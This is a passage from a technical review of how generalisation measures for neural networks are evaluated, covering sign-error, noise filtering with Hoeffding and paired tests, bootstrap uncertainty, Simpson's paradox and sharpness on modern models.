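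The dimension is also hard to estimate. Tan and colleagues repeated the calculation for steps 5,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 15,000 after convergence. Kendall's τ between the rankings from different stretches of the same runs ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Where τ was low, a single estimate could not predict the gap well even if the dimension determined it.

The study also changed the gap without changing the learning rate or batch size. It trained networks first on random labels and then on the correct ones, which is known to make them generalise badly. On AlexNet, both versions of the dimension were correctly higher for these networks. On the five-layer MNIST networks and a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, both were lower, although the gap was larger. When the study varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, neither version changed in line with the gap. Instead,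 the Euclidean dimension and test accuracy both fell and then rose again as the networks became wider.

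## Worst cases and measurement noise

Dziugaite and colleagues score a measure by its worst case, whereas Ψ and K average over many comparisons. Measurement noise is a bigger problem for a worst-case score, because the worst of several thousand comparisons may be the one that chance distorted most. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore first discard differences in the gap that are too small to trust.

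### Why the weakest prediction should count

A theory of generalisation predicts how the gap changes when someone changes a network, for instance by adding layers, so Dziugaite and colleagues judge a theory by its weakest prediction. A measure that predicts the wrong direction only for changes in the learning rate can still have a high Ψ, but it fails as an explanation because it misses some way in which the learning rate affects generalisation.

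But a theory doesn't have to hold everywhere. The low error of a support vector machine, the simple classifier described earlier, can have several explanations, each valid over a different range of changes. Suppose the classifier learns from 10,000 examples, each described by 100 numbers. The oldest theory limits the error to roughly the number of values per example divided by the number of examples, or 1% here. This limit explains the low error well, and it holds for any rule that separates the training examples.

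If someone describes the same examples with a million numbers each and the classifier does equally well, the old limit becomes 10,000%, which explains nothing. A theory based on margins still works, because it depends on how far the data lie from the best possible boundary, not on how many numbers describe each example. But nobody knows that boundary, so in practice people use the size of the learned weights, which predicts the error without causing it.

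Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a test should cover a carefully chosen family of changes, and that a good measure should be right about all of them. If a measure alone determined the generalisation gap, it would order networks correctly whatever someone changed. One clear failure therefore shows that something else also affects the gap, and a good average score can't rule that out.

### Environments and the sign-error

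An environment is a pair of training setups that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, each trained with several seeds. One setup might have three blocks and the other four, with everything else equal. With ten seeds per setup, an environment contains 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the average over these pairs of

½ × [1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)]

Here G and C are the gap and the measure for the network from one setup, and G′ and C′ are the same quantities for the network from the other setup. The function sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A pair therefore adds 0 if the measure and the gap change in the same direction, 1 if they change in opposite directions and ½ if either is tied. If the measure orders 80 of the 100 pairs correctly and the other 20 wrongly, the sign-error is 0.2. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average, and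 a measure that is wrong for every pair scores 1.

The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error over the whole family F of environments:

robust sign-error = max over e in F of sign-error(e)

The six made-up networks from the section on ranking show how the average and maximum sign-error differ. Suppose the values in that table hold for every seed. Only depth changes in six of the nine environments, and only dropout changes in the other three. The measure is always right about depth and always wrong about dropout, so the mean sign-error is 3 ÷ 9 = 1/3 and the robust sign-error is 1.

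Dziugaite and colleagues describe Ψ as analogous to the mean sign-error, with (1 − Ψ) ÷ 2 as the conversion. For these networks Ψ was 0, which converts to 0.5, but the mean sign-error was 1/3. The two differ because Ψ weights depth and dropout equally, while the mean weights every environment equally, and depth has twice as many environments as dropout because it takes three values. Any average over environments depends on how many values the researcher chose for each hyperparameter.

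### Filtering out differences that are too small

The gap is an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of test images. If two networks have nearly the same true gap, chance decides which one looks better, and no measure can predict that. Dziugaite and colleagues deal with this as follows:

1. For each pair of networks, take half the difference between the two measured gaps and call it ε.
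2. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, says that a gap measured on m test images is wrong by ε or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²).
3. If both gaps are wrong by less than ε, their order must be correct. The probability of this is at least χ = (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))².
4. Discard the pair if χ is 0.5 or less. Otherwise give it the weight χ − 0.5.
5. Discard the whole environment if too few pairs effectively remain.
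6. Compute the sign-error as a weighted average over the remaining pairs.

Every test set in the study has 10,000 images, so the condition in step 4 becomes

1 − 2e^(−20,000ε²) > √0.5 = 0.707

e^(−20,000ε²) < 0.146

20,000ε² > 1.92

ε > 0.0098

The gaps must differ by twice this amount, or about 1.96 percentage points. (The match with the 1.96 standard errors of an ordinary significance test is a coincidence.) The weight is 0.03 for a difference of 2 points, 0.33 for 2.5 points and 0.46 for 3 points, and levels off at 0.5. The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images. SVHN has about 26,000 test images, so using all of them would have lowered its threshold to about 1.2 points.

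Step 5 uses the effective sample size, which is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all 100 pairs have the same weight, the effective sample size is 100. If instead 20 pairs differ by 2 points, one pair differs by 4 points, and the filter discards the rest, the 4-point pair has a weight of 0.50, almost as much as the other 20 pairs together, and the effective sample size is only 4.8. Dziugaite and colleagues drop every environment with an effective sample size below 12, a threshold meant to estimate the sign-error to within about a third of its standard deviation. This is probably optimistic, because the 100 pairs come from only 20 networks, and two networks with unusual test errors could produce most of the pairs that pass the filter.

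In the six-network example, the filter removes the environment with gaps of 10 and 9 points, where the measure was wrong. The remaining eight environments have a mean sign-error of 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and a maximum that is still 1. The environment with gaps of 15 and 13 points barely passes. Its pairs have a weight of only 0.03 each, but weights matter only relative to those of other pairs in the same environment, so it counts as much as the environment with gaps of 20 and 10.

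The bracket in step 3 of the formula should be set to zero whenever it is negative. Without this correction, two equal gaps give an ε of 0 and a bracket of −1, which squares to 1. The pair then gets the maximum weight of 0.5, although it contains no information about order. Other pairs whose gaps differ by less than about 0.56 points also get weight they should not have, though less than 0.5. The original code probably makes this correction, since so few environments with nearly equal gaps survived the filter. Nakai and colleagues reuse the sign-error and the filter and print the same formula, so their code should be checked for the correction too.

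Dziugaite and colleagues also computed the sign-errors without the filter. The mean was generally higher, as expected if the order of many pairs was due to chance, but the maximum hardly changed. Noise in the test set therefore doesn't explain the worst failures, which occur where the gaps clearly differ.

*Predictable Scaling* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea. It computes a rank correlation only over differences above a noise threshold, on the grounds that any ranking among smaller differences is arbitrary. This treats all the remaining differences alike, which is easier to explain but makes the score jump when a difference crosses the threshold.

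### Whether a paired test would keep more pairs

A threshold of almost 2 points is strict, since changing one hyperparameter often changes the test error by less. The threshold is this large partly because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate and is loose for most of them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives an example with 50,000 test images and models of 75.6% accuracy. An exact calculation guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracies of 257,397 models are all within one point of their true accuracies. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for only about 550 models.

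The filter also ignores that the two networks usually classify the same test images. Multiplying the two probabilities in step 3 wrongly assumes that their measurement errors are independent. Adding the two chances of failure instead avoids this assumption and raises the threshold slightly, to 2.04 points. Networks tend to misclassify the same images, so much of the chance error from the choice of test set affects both equally and cancels when one subtracts their test errors. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that ImageNet models are right or wrong together much more often than independent models would be. For any two of them, the images that only the less accurate model classified correctly made up under 9% of the total, and usually under 5%.

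McNemar's test uses this overlap by counting only the images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. Suppose two networks make 1,000 and 900 errors on the same 10,000 images, and on 900 images exactly one of them is right. The better network is then right on 500 of these and the other on 400. If the networks were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand times. The paired test would therefore keep the pair with gaps of 10 and 9 points that the filter discards.

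The smallest difference in test error that McNemar's test can detect depends on how often the two networks disagree. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds give different labels to about as many test images as each gets wrong. At a test error of 12%, that is about 1,200 of the 10,000 test images. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference in errors must then exceed about 1.96 × √1,200 = 68 images, or 0.68 percentage points. This figure is rough. McNemar's test ignores images that both networks get wrong, which lowers the threshold, but networks with different hyperparameters probably disagree more often, which raises it.

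| Rule, for 10,000 test images and 12% test error | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding filter | 1.96 points |
| Ordinary test that treats the test sets as separate | 0.90 points |
| Paired test on the same images | About 0.7 points |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing Hoeffding's inequality, and a smaller part from pairing. Pairing alone is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many test images. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gain on 40 pairs of language models, where the unpaired formula needed a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired test. The gain from pairing is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' correct and wrong answers. Paired comparisons still resolve smaller differences on larger test sets. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classifiers, they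 could resolve differences of about 0.35 points on 38,377 documents but only 1.2 to 2.4 points on 1,001.

A paired test would probably recover many pairs whose gaps differ by between 0.7 and 1.96 points. But it would allow more false alarms, since one in twenty pairs of equally good networks would pass at the usual 5% level. Requiring a difference of three standard errors would prevent most of these false alarms and still allow a threshold of about 1 point. The test can't compare a CIFAR-10 network with an SVHN network, because they have no test images in common. It also needs a record of each network's answer on each test image. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) could not run it for one of its comparisons because an earlier program had saved only overall accuracies. Saving these answers takes very little storage, and anyone training a new collection of networks should do it.

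Neither rule is too strict about differences between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained ResNets 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of four training lengths, and compared their errors on two separate parts of the test set. As training got longer, the two errors became uncorrelated. Among fully trained networks with the same setup, the one that does best on a given set of test images mostly just happens to suit those images, so it would be unfair to expect a measure to predict which one it will be.

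### What the 24 measures got wrong

Each environment consists of two setups, and each of the study's 1,000 setups belongs to 16 environments, so there are 8,000 distinct environments. Dziugaite and colleagues count each one in both orders, which gives 16,000. At 100 pairs per environment, that makes 1.6 million comparisons for every measure.

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each measure had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair that counted. However, the failures differ a lot between hyperparameters.

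The effect of training-set size was the easiest to predict. Most measures correctly predicted that more data narrows the generalisation gap, partly because every measure is divided by the number of examples. Norm-based measures did better than the others on changes in learning rate.

Depth was much harder. Every measure failed completely somewhere, and many failed in most environments. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better, but their success was uneven. One of them, magnitude-scaled sharpness with random noise, performed well when the depth changed from three blocks to four, was only partly reliable from three to six, and failed completely from four to five. Filtering left no environments for the change from five to six. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

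Width gave the least evidence, since only 328 of its 4,000 environments passed the filter. Across those 328, every measure had a worst sign-error close to 1. A reviewer of Dziugaite and colleagues' paper asked whether a wider range of widths would have avoided the problem, which seems likely.

When Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the analysis on SVHN alone, every measure still failed completely in at least one environment. But the 90th percentile of sign-error was now much closer to zero for many measures, so their sign-error was low in at least 90% of environments. The path norm made no errors on depth.

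Some of these results contradict the 2019 study. On CIFAR-10, no measure was much better than chance on average when depth changed, while Jiang and colleagues found several that predicted the effect of depth well, including the path norm, which scored 0.934. The two studies used different depths, and most of the 2019 networks had dropout, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. Both studies found that the path norm and the sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measures are good on average, and that spectral measures are poor.

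The averages can also mislead within the study, because a measure can score well without being a good theory of generalisation. Another reviewer noted that parameter count was the best measure on average in the submitted version of the paper. A plausible explanation is that it correctly predicted the effect of training-set size because it was divided by the number of examples, it scored exactly 0.5 wherever it was tied, and the filter left few environments in which width changed.

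### One odd case among thousands

Robust sign-error is a maximum over thousands of environments, so a single odd case can determine it. A measure that is right in 7,999 environments and wrong in one gets the same robust sign-error as a measure that is always wrong. One reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues remained unconvinced after reading their response, calling the weakest-link argument "only poetically justified". Another pointed out that the maximum depends on which environments the study includes, and that using only two widths would probably have changed the results. The maximum also never falls as a study adds environments, which makes robust sign-errors from grids of different sizes hard to compare.

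Chance can also raise the robust sign-error. Suppose a measure has a true sign-error of 0.3 in each of 5,000 environments, and each environment has 12 independent pairs. The measure would order nine or more pairs wrongly in about eight environments, so its robust sign-error would be at least 0.75, although it is equally good everywhere. The chance of it getting all 12 pairs wrong in even one environment is below 1 in 300. Such accidents are more common when pairs share networks, but the reported failures are probably real, especially as they cluster in particular kinds of network.

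A measure that affects the generalisation gap can still fail the test, even without measurement noise. For example, the gap could depend on both sharpness and another property that dropout changes. Sharpness would then predict the wrong direction whenever the other property had a larger, opposite effect. A robust sign-error of 1 therefore refutes the claim that the measure alone explains the gap, but not the claim that it is part of the explanation.

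Dziugaite and colleagues accept that the choice of environments matters. They treat it as part of the claim, because the family of environments defines the range of phenomena the theory should explain. They also give three practical answers to the objection. One is to report the whole distribution of sign-errors, including the mean and the 90th percentile. This is necessary anyway, because all 24 measures have a maximum sign-error of 1, so the maximum can't be used to rank them.

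The 90th percentile needs care because it depends on the mix of environments. If the filter had removed only environments with a change in width, the 328 of that kind left would make up less than 3% of the total. A measure could then be wrong in all 328 and still have a 90th percentile of 0.

Splitting the environments by hyperparameter is therefore just as important, and Nakai and colleagues do this too. For their Network-in-Network models and the gap on corrupted images, many measures had a mean sign-error near or above 0.5 when the learning rate changed, but a much wider range of measures did well when weight decay changed. The relevant results depend on which hyperparameter someone is choosing.

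The most useful answer is to find out where the failures are. Dziugaite and colleagues did this on SVHN for the PAC-Bayes measure that uses the size of the weights. They listed the environments with a sign-error above 0.01 and looked for settings that they had in common:

| Changed hyperparameter | Environments with errors | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 350 or 400 channels per layer, learning rate of 0.001 or 0.0016, 6,250 training images |
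| Width | 16 | Two blocks, one of the three highest learning rates, fewer than 50,000 training images |

The measure's errors on depth came from wide networks trained slowly on little data, which suggests a specific question for theorists. An average would have shown only a small loss of accuracy. But limits found this way need testing on new networks, because one can nearly always find a description that fits 10 failures after seeing them.

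How finely one divides the networks into environments also affects the result. Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change, such as from two blocks to three, regardless of width, learning rate and data. For some measures, including magnitude-scaled sharpness, the worst sign-error fell far below 1 because pooling averaged out the cases in which they failed. Anyone who reports a low robust sign-error should therefore state exactly what counts as one environment.

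### How uncertain the scores are

A summary score such as Ψ or a mean sign-error is itself uncertain, and the simplest way to see this is to repeat the experiment. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did so in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, training 36,000 models that covered eight architectures on each of five datasets. They made 30 runs for each architecture on each dataset. In each run, they used a new split of the data and selected the best of 30 random choices of hyperparameters.

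Eight architectures make 28 pairs. Between two runs on CIFAR-10, an average of 2.5 pairs changed order, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.82. On a paraphrase recognition task, an average of 7.2 pairs changed order, and τ was about 0.5. Even repeating the experiment exactly could therefore predict the ranking on the second task only moderately well, so a measure with a τ of 0.5 on such data might already be as good as the data allow.

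A few seeds per setup are often too few for a significance test. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* points out that with three seeds the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired data, can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. Three differences have only eight possible patterns of signs, and the two most extreme, all positive and all negative, together have probability 2/8 under the null hypothesis. With five seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.06, so reaching 0.05 takes at least six.

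If retraining everything takes too much compute, one can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. One draws a new collection at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the scores gives an interval, which depends on the kind of unit drawn.

Resampling individual environments gives intervals that are too narrow, because environments share networks. In the six-network example, each network appears in three of the nine environments. In the study by Dziugaite and colleagues, one unusual setup would affect 16 environments. Nakai and colleagues resample groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter. These groups can also share trained networks, so Nakai and colleagues describe their intervals as summaries of stability, not as formal confidence intervals.

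It is better to draw whole setups, with all their seeds, and to weight each environment by the product of the number of times each of its two setups was drawn. Suppose the six draws from the example give networks 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6. The environment of networks 1 and 3 gets a weight of 2 × 1 = 2, that of networks 4 and 6 also gets 2, and that of networks 3 and 4 gets 1. All others get zero. The measure is wrong only for networks 3 and 4, where dropout changes, so the mean sign-error in this draw is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Another draw might give 0.6, and the spread across draws shows how much the result depends on the particular setups.

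Fregonara and colleagues instead keep the architectures fixed and resample the runs within each one. This estimates how much the ranking would change if someone trained the same architectures again. Drawing whole setups gives wider intervals and estimates how much the ranking would change with other setups from the same grid, which is usually more relevant to a generalisation measure. Neither method works for the robust sign-error. A resampled collection can't contain a worse environment than the original one, so the maximum can only stay the same or fall, and the interval will be misleading.

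### The best of 40 measures

When many measures are compared on the same networks, the best score is also partly luck. If 40 useless measures rank 32 networks at random, Kendall's τ for each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the best of the 40 will score about 0.27 on average. The best would average about 0.10 with 200 networks and about 0.03 with 2,187.

Unlike in this example, many measures in real studies belong to the same family and have similar scores, so 40 measures provide fewer than 40 independent chances of a high score by luck. But real measures also follow hyperparameters, which makes such luck much more likely. A measure that depends only on depth has three values in the 2019 grid, and if those happen to be in the right order, it gets a substantial τ however many networks there are. Shuffling a measure's values among the values of a hyperparameter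 reproduces this kind of luck, whereas shuffling them among individual networks doesn't. For example, one such shuffle exchanges the measures of all two-block and all eight-block networks.

Fregonara and colleagues studied a similar kind of selection, in which researchers use the test set to choose the best of 30 hyperparameter configurations. Compared with choosing on validation data, this raised test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. For 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

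When all eight architectures had the same advantage, the ranking stayed the same on three datasets, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. Those pairs differed by only 0.30 and 0.14 points, with standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.88, so the data could not reliably distinguish them. When only one architecture had the advantage, it moved up the ranking in 18 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset.

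A new generalisation measure often has this kind of unfair advantage. Its inventors may have tried many versions on the same networks and kept the best one, while the older measures stay as they were published. One can avoid this by choosing the version on some of the setups and reporting its score only on the others. Where possible, all setups that share a value of a hyperparameter should go in the same part of the split. If both parts contain the same depths and learning rates, a version that has adapted to these will score well on both.

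A correction for multiple tests is an easier but weaker safeguard. If researchers test 40 useless measures at the usual threshold of 0.05, about two will pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by 40, to 0.00125, keeps the chance of any false success at about 5%. The researchers have to divide by the number of versions they tried, including unpublished ones, and readers rarely know that number.

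## Testing beyond the setups where the measure succeeded

A measure can score well on every test described so far and still work only for the kind of network it was developed on. The two large studies give reason to worry about this, because their results conflict on depth, the hyperparameter on which several measures did best in 2019.

### The disagreement over depth

Jiang and colleagues found that the path norm had a rank correlation of 0.934 among CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in depth, so it ordered about 97% of the pairs correctly. Dziugaite and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and found no measure that did much better on average than a coin flip.

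They list several differences between the studies: theirs combined CIFAR-10 with house numbers, filtered out noisy comparisons, used other hyperparameter ranges and trained without dropout. Two of these can't explain the disagreement. The house numbers didn't affect the coin-flip result, which comes from a separate analysis of CIFAR-10. The noise filter generally lowered the mean sign-error, so without it the 2020 scores would probably have been worse and the disagreement larger.

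That leaves the networks themselves, and the 2019 and 2020 collections have no setup in common. Two thirds of the 2019 networks had dropout and two thirds had weight decay, while the 2020 networks had neither. The lowest learning rate for momentum SGD in 2019, 0.01, was the highest in 2020. Three quarters of the 2020 setups had at most 25,000 training images, compared with 50,000 in 2019. The 2019 networks had 2, 4 or 8 blocks, so different depths were at least a factor of two apart, whereas many of the 2020 comparisons were between networks one block apart.

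The depth test was also easy to pass in the 2019 grid. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95% of the pairs, so any quantity that always falls with depth would score 0.909, whatever it measures. The sum of the layers' spectral norms, a poor measure overall, scored exactly 0.909, and the path norm scored only 0.025 higher. The score such a quantity gets also depends on when training stops, and was 0.752 on networks that stopped at a loss of 0.1.

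Measures that simply fall with depth would do no better than chance on the 2020 collection if deeper networks there did not reliably have smaller gaps. Readers can check this in the data that Dziugaite and colleagues released. Parameter count always rises with depth, so its sign-error for changes in depth on CIFAR-10 shows how depth affected the gap. A value near 0.5 would mean that depth had no consistent effect, and a value near 1 would mean that depth shrank the gap as usual but the measures failed to predict it.

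The results on house numbers fit the first explanation. On that dataset, the deeper network had the smaller gap in every pair of the 2019 study, and the path norm scored 0.985. The path norm also made no errors on depth there in the 2020 study. Its success with depth therefore carried over to a new grid on this dataset but not on the other.

One could test whether dropout is responsible by rescoring the 81 setups in the 2019 collection that use momentum SGD with neither dropout nor weight decay. These setups form 27 groups of three depths. If the path norm still scores above 0.9 on these groups, dropout and weight decay are not the cause, and the learning rate, the training set size and the steps in depth remain as possible causes.

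### Freezing the measure before the test

The disagreement came to light because a second team happened to choose other ranges. A researcher can look for such failures on purpose:

1. Divide the setups by their settings before computing anything. Hold back whole values, such as one dataset, one architecture and the largest depth.
2. Develop the measure on the other setups. This includes choosing between versions and setting constants, such as the size of the weight change in a sharpness measure.
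3. Freeze the measure. Write down the formula, every constant, the direction that counts as good, the score, the level that counts as success, and the baselines it has to beat.
4. Score the measure once on each held-out part, and report the parts separately.
5. State the scope, meaning the conditions under which the measure reached the chosen level and those under which it did not.

The 2020 contest came close to this procedure by scoring entries on private tasks, but its score ignored the direction. Suppose a researcher follows all five steps and requires a mean sign-error of at most 0.2:

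| Made-up networks | Mean sign-error |
|---|---|
| Development: convolutional, 2, 4 or 8 blocks, CIFAR-10 | 0.08 |
| Held out: 3 or 6 blocks | 0.11 |
| Held out: 16 blocks | 0.19 |
| Held out: house numbers | 0.14 |
| Held out: CIFAR-10 with data augmentation | 0.47 |
| Held out: transformers | 0.60 |

The measure works for depths between those used in development, and barely passes at twice the largest of them. It has no predictive value for networks trained with data augmentation. On transformers (the architecture behind language models, also common for images) it does worse than chance, and the researcher can't reverse its direction to correct this, because step 3 fixed the direction. The scope is therefore convolutional networks of up to 16 blocks, trained without augmentation on either of two small image sets.

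The baselines also need testing on the new setups. The rule that deeper networks have smaller gaps holds on house numbers as well as CIFAR-10, so a measure that transfers no better than this rule adds nothing. Two thousand networks trained on one new dataset give a precise score for that dataset, but only one observation of how the measure transfers to new datasets. The held-out networks can serve as a test only once, because if the researcher repairs the measure after seeing it fail with augmentation, those networks have become development data.

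### Simpson's paradox

A measure can also seem to succeed or fail because of the way a study mixes its networks. In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group weakens or reverses when someone combines the groups. The six made-up networks below have two depths and three strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | 4 layers: measure | 4 layers: gap | 8 layers: measure | 8 layers: gap |
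|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 20 | 4.0 | 12 |
| Weak | 2.8 | 18 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Strong | 2.6 | 16 | 3.6 | 8 |

The measure rises with the gap among the networks with 4 layers and among those with 8 layers, and the Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ are both 1 in each group. Across all six networks, the Pearson correlation is −0.76 and Kendall's τ is −0.2, because the deeper networks have higher values of the measure and smaller gaps.

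Both results are correct. The measure is a good guide for choosing the weight decay at a fixed depth, but a bad one for choosing the depth. Two sound studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it. One that used only networks with 8 layers would find the measure perfect, while one that used many depths and a single weight decay would find it always wrong.

### The contest networks, group by group

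Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in about 150 networks from the public part of the 2020 contest. They grouped the networks by depth and compared several measures with test accuracy. Within each group, the networks differed mainly in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

Two of the measures show the paradox. The first is based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input. It is the logarithm of the squared norm, averaged over the layers. The second, Alpha, describes how quickly large values become rare among all the squared stretching factors of a layer. If the number of squared factors of size λ is proportional to λ^−α, doubling λ divides the number by 4 when α is 2 and by 16 when α is 4. Alpha is the average of α over the layers. Generalisation bounds suggest that networks with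 smaller spectral norms should be more accurate, and a theory by Martin and Mahoney suggests the same for networks with smaller Alpha. Both measures should therefore have a negative τ with test accuracy.

| Networks | Spectral norm | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| House numbers, 10 layers, larger group | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| House numbers, 10 layers, group of six networks | 0.47 | −0.87 |
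| House numbers, 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| House numbers, all groups together | Falls as accuracy rises | Rises with accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, six separate groups | 0.41 to 0.73 | −0.55 to −0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, all groups together | Rises with accuracy | Falls as accuracy rises |

Within groups, the spectral norm trends in the wrong direction or shows no trend, while Alpha trends in the right direction in every group. When Martin and Mahoney combined the house-number groups, both trends reversed. Someone who saw only the combined networks would have concluded that the data support the bounds and contradict the theory behind Alpha.

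Martin and Mahoney introduced Alpha as a measure of network quality after a preliminary look at the networks in this table, so it still needs to be tested on others. Training accuracy also had a stronger rank correlation with test accuracy than Alpha did in two of the six CIFAR-10 groups (0.54 against 0.52 and 0.60 against 0.51, ignoring the sign).

Martin and Mahoney's older measure, AlphaHat, multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its squared spectral norm. It existed before the contest, so the contest networks are a fair held-out test of it. AlphaHat passed on house numbers, where τ was between −0.87 and −0.14 within groups and the paradox disappeared. It failed on CIFAR-10, where τ was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five groups and 0.70, the wrong sign, in the sixth. Martin and Mahoney present AlphaHat as a success and suspect that many of the CIFAR-10 networks trained for too long.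 They may be right, but they identified such networks by comparing training accuracy with test accuracy, so a user without test data could not tell whether a new network falls within AlphaHat's scope.

### Sharpness in modern training

Sharpness did best in the 2019 study, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on networks very different from the small convolutional ones on which it had succeeded. They used adaptive sharpness, which limits the change in each weight in proportion to its magnitude. For the networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a weight w may change by at most 0.002 × |w| in the main version, and for the language networks by at most 0.0005 × |w|. The measure is the largest rise in loss that such changes can cause, averaged over batches of 256 training examples.

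Even when the weight changes are scaled, sharpness still depends on the size of the network's output scores. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its output scores by ten pushes both the loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing any prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed a version of sharpness that first divides the scores for each example by their standard deviation.

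They made the test easier than the 2019 one by comparing only networks with the same architecture. They counted sharpness as successful if it correlated strongly with test error, or at least if the flattest networks all generalised well, even if some sharp ones did too.

| Networks | What varied | Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
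| 72 copies of CLIP, an image network pretrained with captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay and others | No useful ranking on ImageNet, negative on three sets of altered or unusual images |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, mixup, sharpness-reducing training | 0.30 for one version, −0.36 for the other |
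| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | As for ResNet-18 | −0.68 without rescaled scores |

Neither kind of success occurred in any of these settings. The ImageNet networks had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences to predict. Sharpness with rescaled scores split the networks neatly into two clusters according to whether they were trained with dropout or a similar method, but the clusters did not correspond to lower and higher test error.

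On an ordinary test set, the differences between BERT copies trained with different seeds are mostly luck, so it may be unfair to expect sharpness to predict them. But the copies also differed greatly on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, with errors from about 45% to 95% on one set. Sharpness did not predict these differences either, and they are far too large to be luck in the choice of test examples.

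Andriushchenko and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks to check whether sharpness had failed on ImageNet because the architecture was new, the dataset was too large, or the networks had not fitted their training data closely enough for sharpness to reflect curvature. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper networks had clearly higher test errors. The correlation became weak or negative when they combined the groups, as in Simpson's paradox. For the transformers, it was not strongly positive even within groups. The results were similar for 12 definitions of sharpness, which makes the failure more convincing.

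A low learning rate tends to produce a sharp network, which explains some of the changes of sign. A low rate can hurt a network trained from scratch, but in fine-tuning it preserves what the network learned from a much larger dataset. This helps on unusual images, so the sharper copies of CLIP did better on them.

To see which kind of sharpness matters, Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a simple linear predictor in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute coefficient. A predictor with coefficients 3, 0 and 0 has a sum of 3 and a maximum of 3, while one with coefficients 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 has a sum of 4.5 and a maximum of 1.5. The first is therefore flatter on average, and the second is flatter in the worst case. Which measure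 predicts test error better depends on the data: the sum does if only a few inputs matter in the true relationship, and the maximum does if all of them matter equally. Even the right measure reached a τ of only about 0.8 on 200 such predictors.

### Measures that come with conditions

Two recent studies of curvature state the conditions under which their measures should work. This makes their claims easier to test if users can check whether those conditions hold.

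The measure in *Flatness After All?*, which reached a τ of 0.84, is the soft rank of the curvature:

soft rank = h₁ ÷ (h₁ + λ) + h₂ ÷ (h₂ + λ) + …

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the curvatures of the loss in different directions around the trained weights, and λ is the strength of weight decay. A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is much larger than λ, and almost 0 if it is much smaller. With λ = 0.01 and curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, the soft rank is 0.999 + 0.990 + 0.091, or about 2.1.

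For large training sets, the soft rank divided by the number of examples equals the expected gap between training and test loss under two conditions. The network's errors and confidence must be unrelated to the way its outputs respond to changes in the weights. The network must also be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the images it calls a dog with 70% probability are dogs. For an uncalibrated network, the estimate needs a correction factor that compares the variation of the gradients with the curvature. This factor can't be estimated from the training data if the network is overfitted, because the factor shrinks towards zero on the training examples but can grow without limit on new ones if the network makes confident mistakes.

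Requiring calibration probably excludes many of the networks in the earlier sections. A network trained until its cross-entropy reaches 0.01 is almost certain about its training images. If it is nearly as confident on new images and gets 12% of them wrong, it is far from calibrated. Checking calibration properly also takes labelled images that the network has not seen, which could be used to count its mistakes directly.

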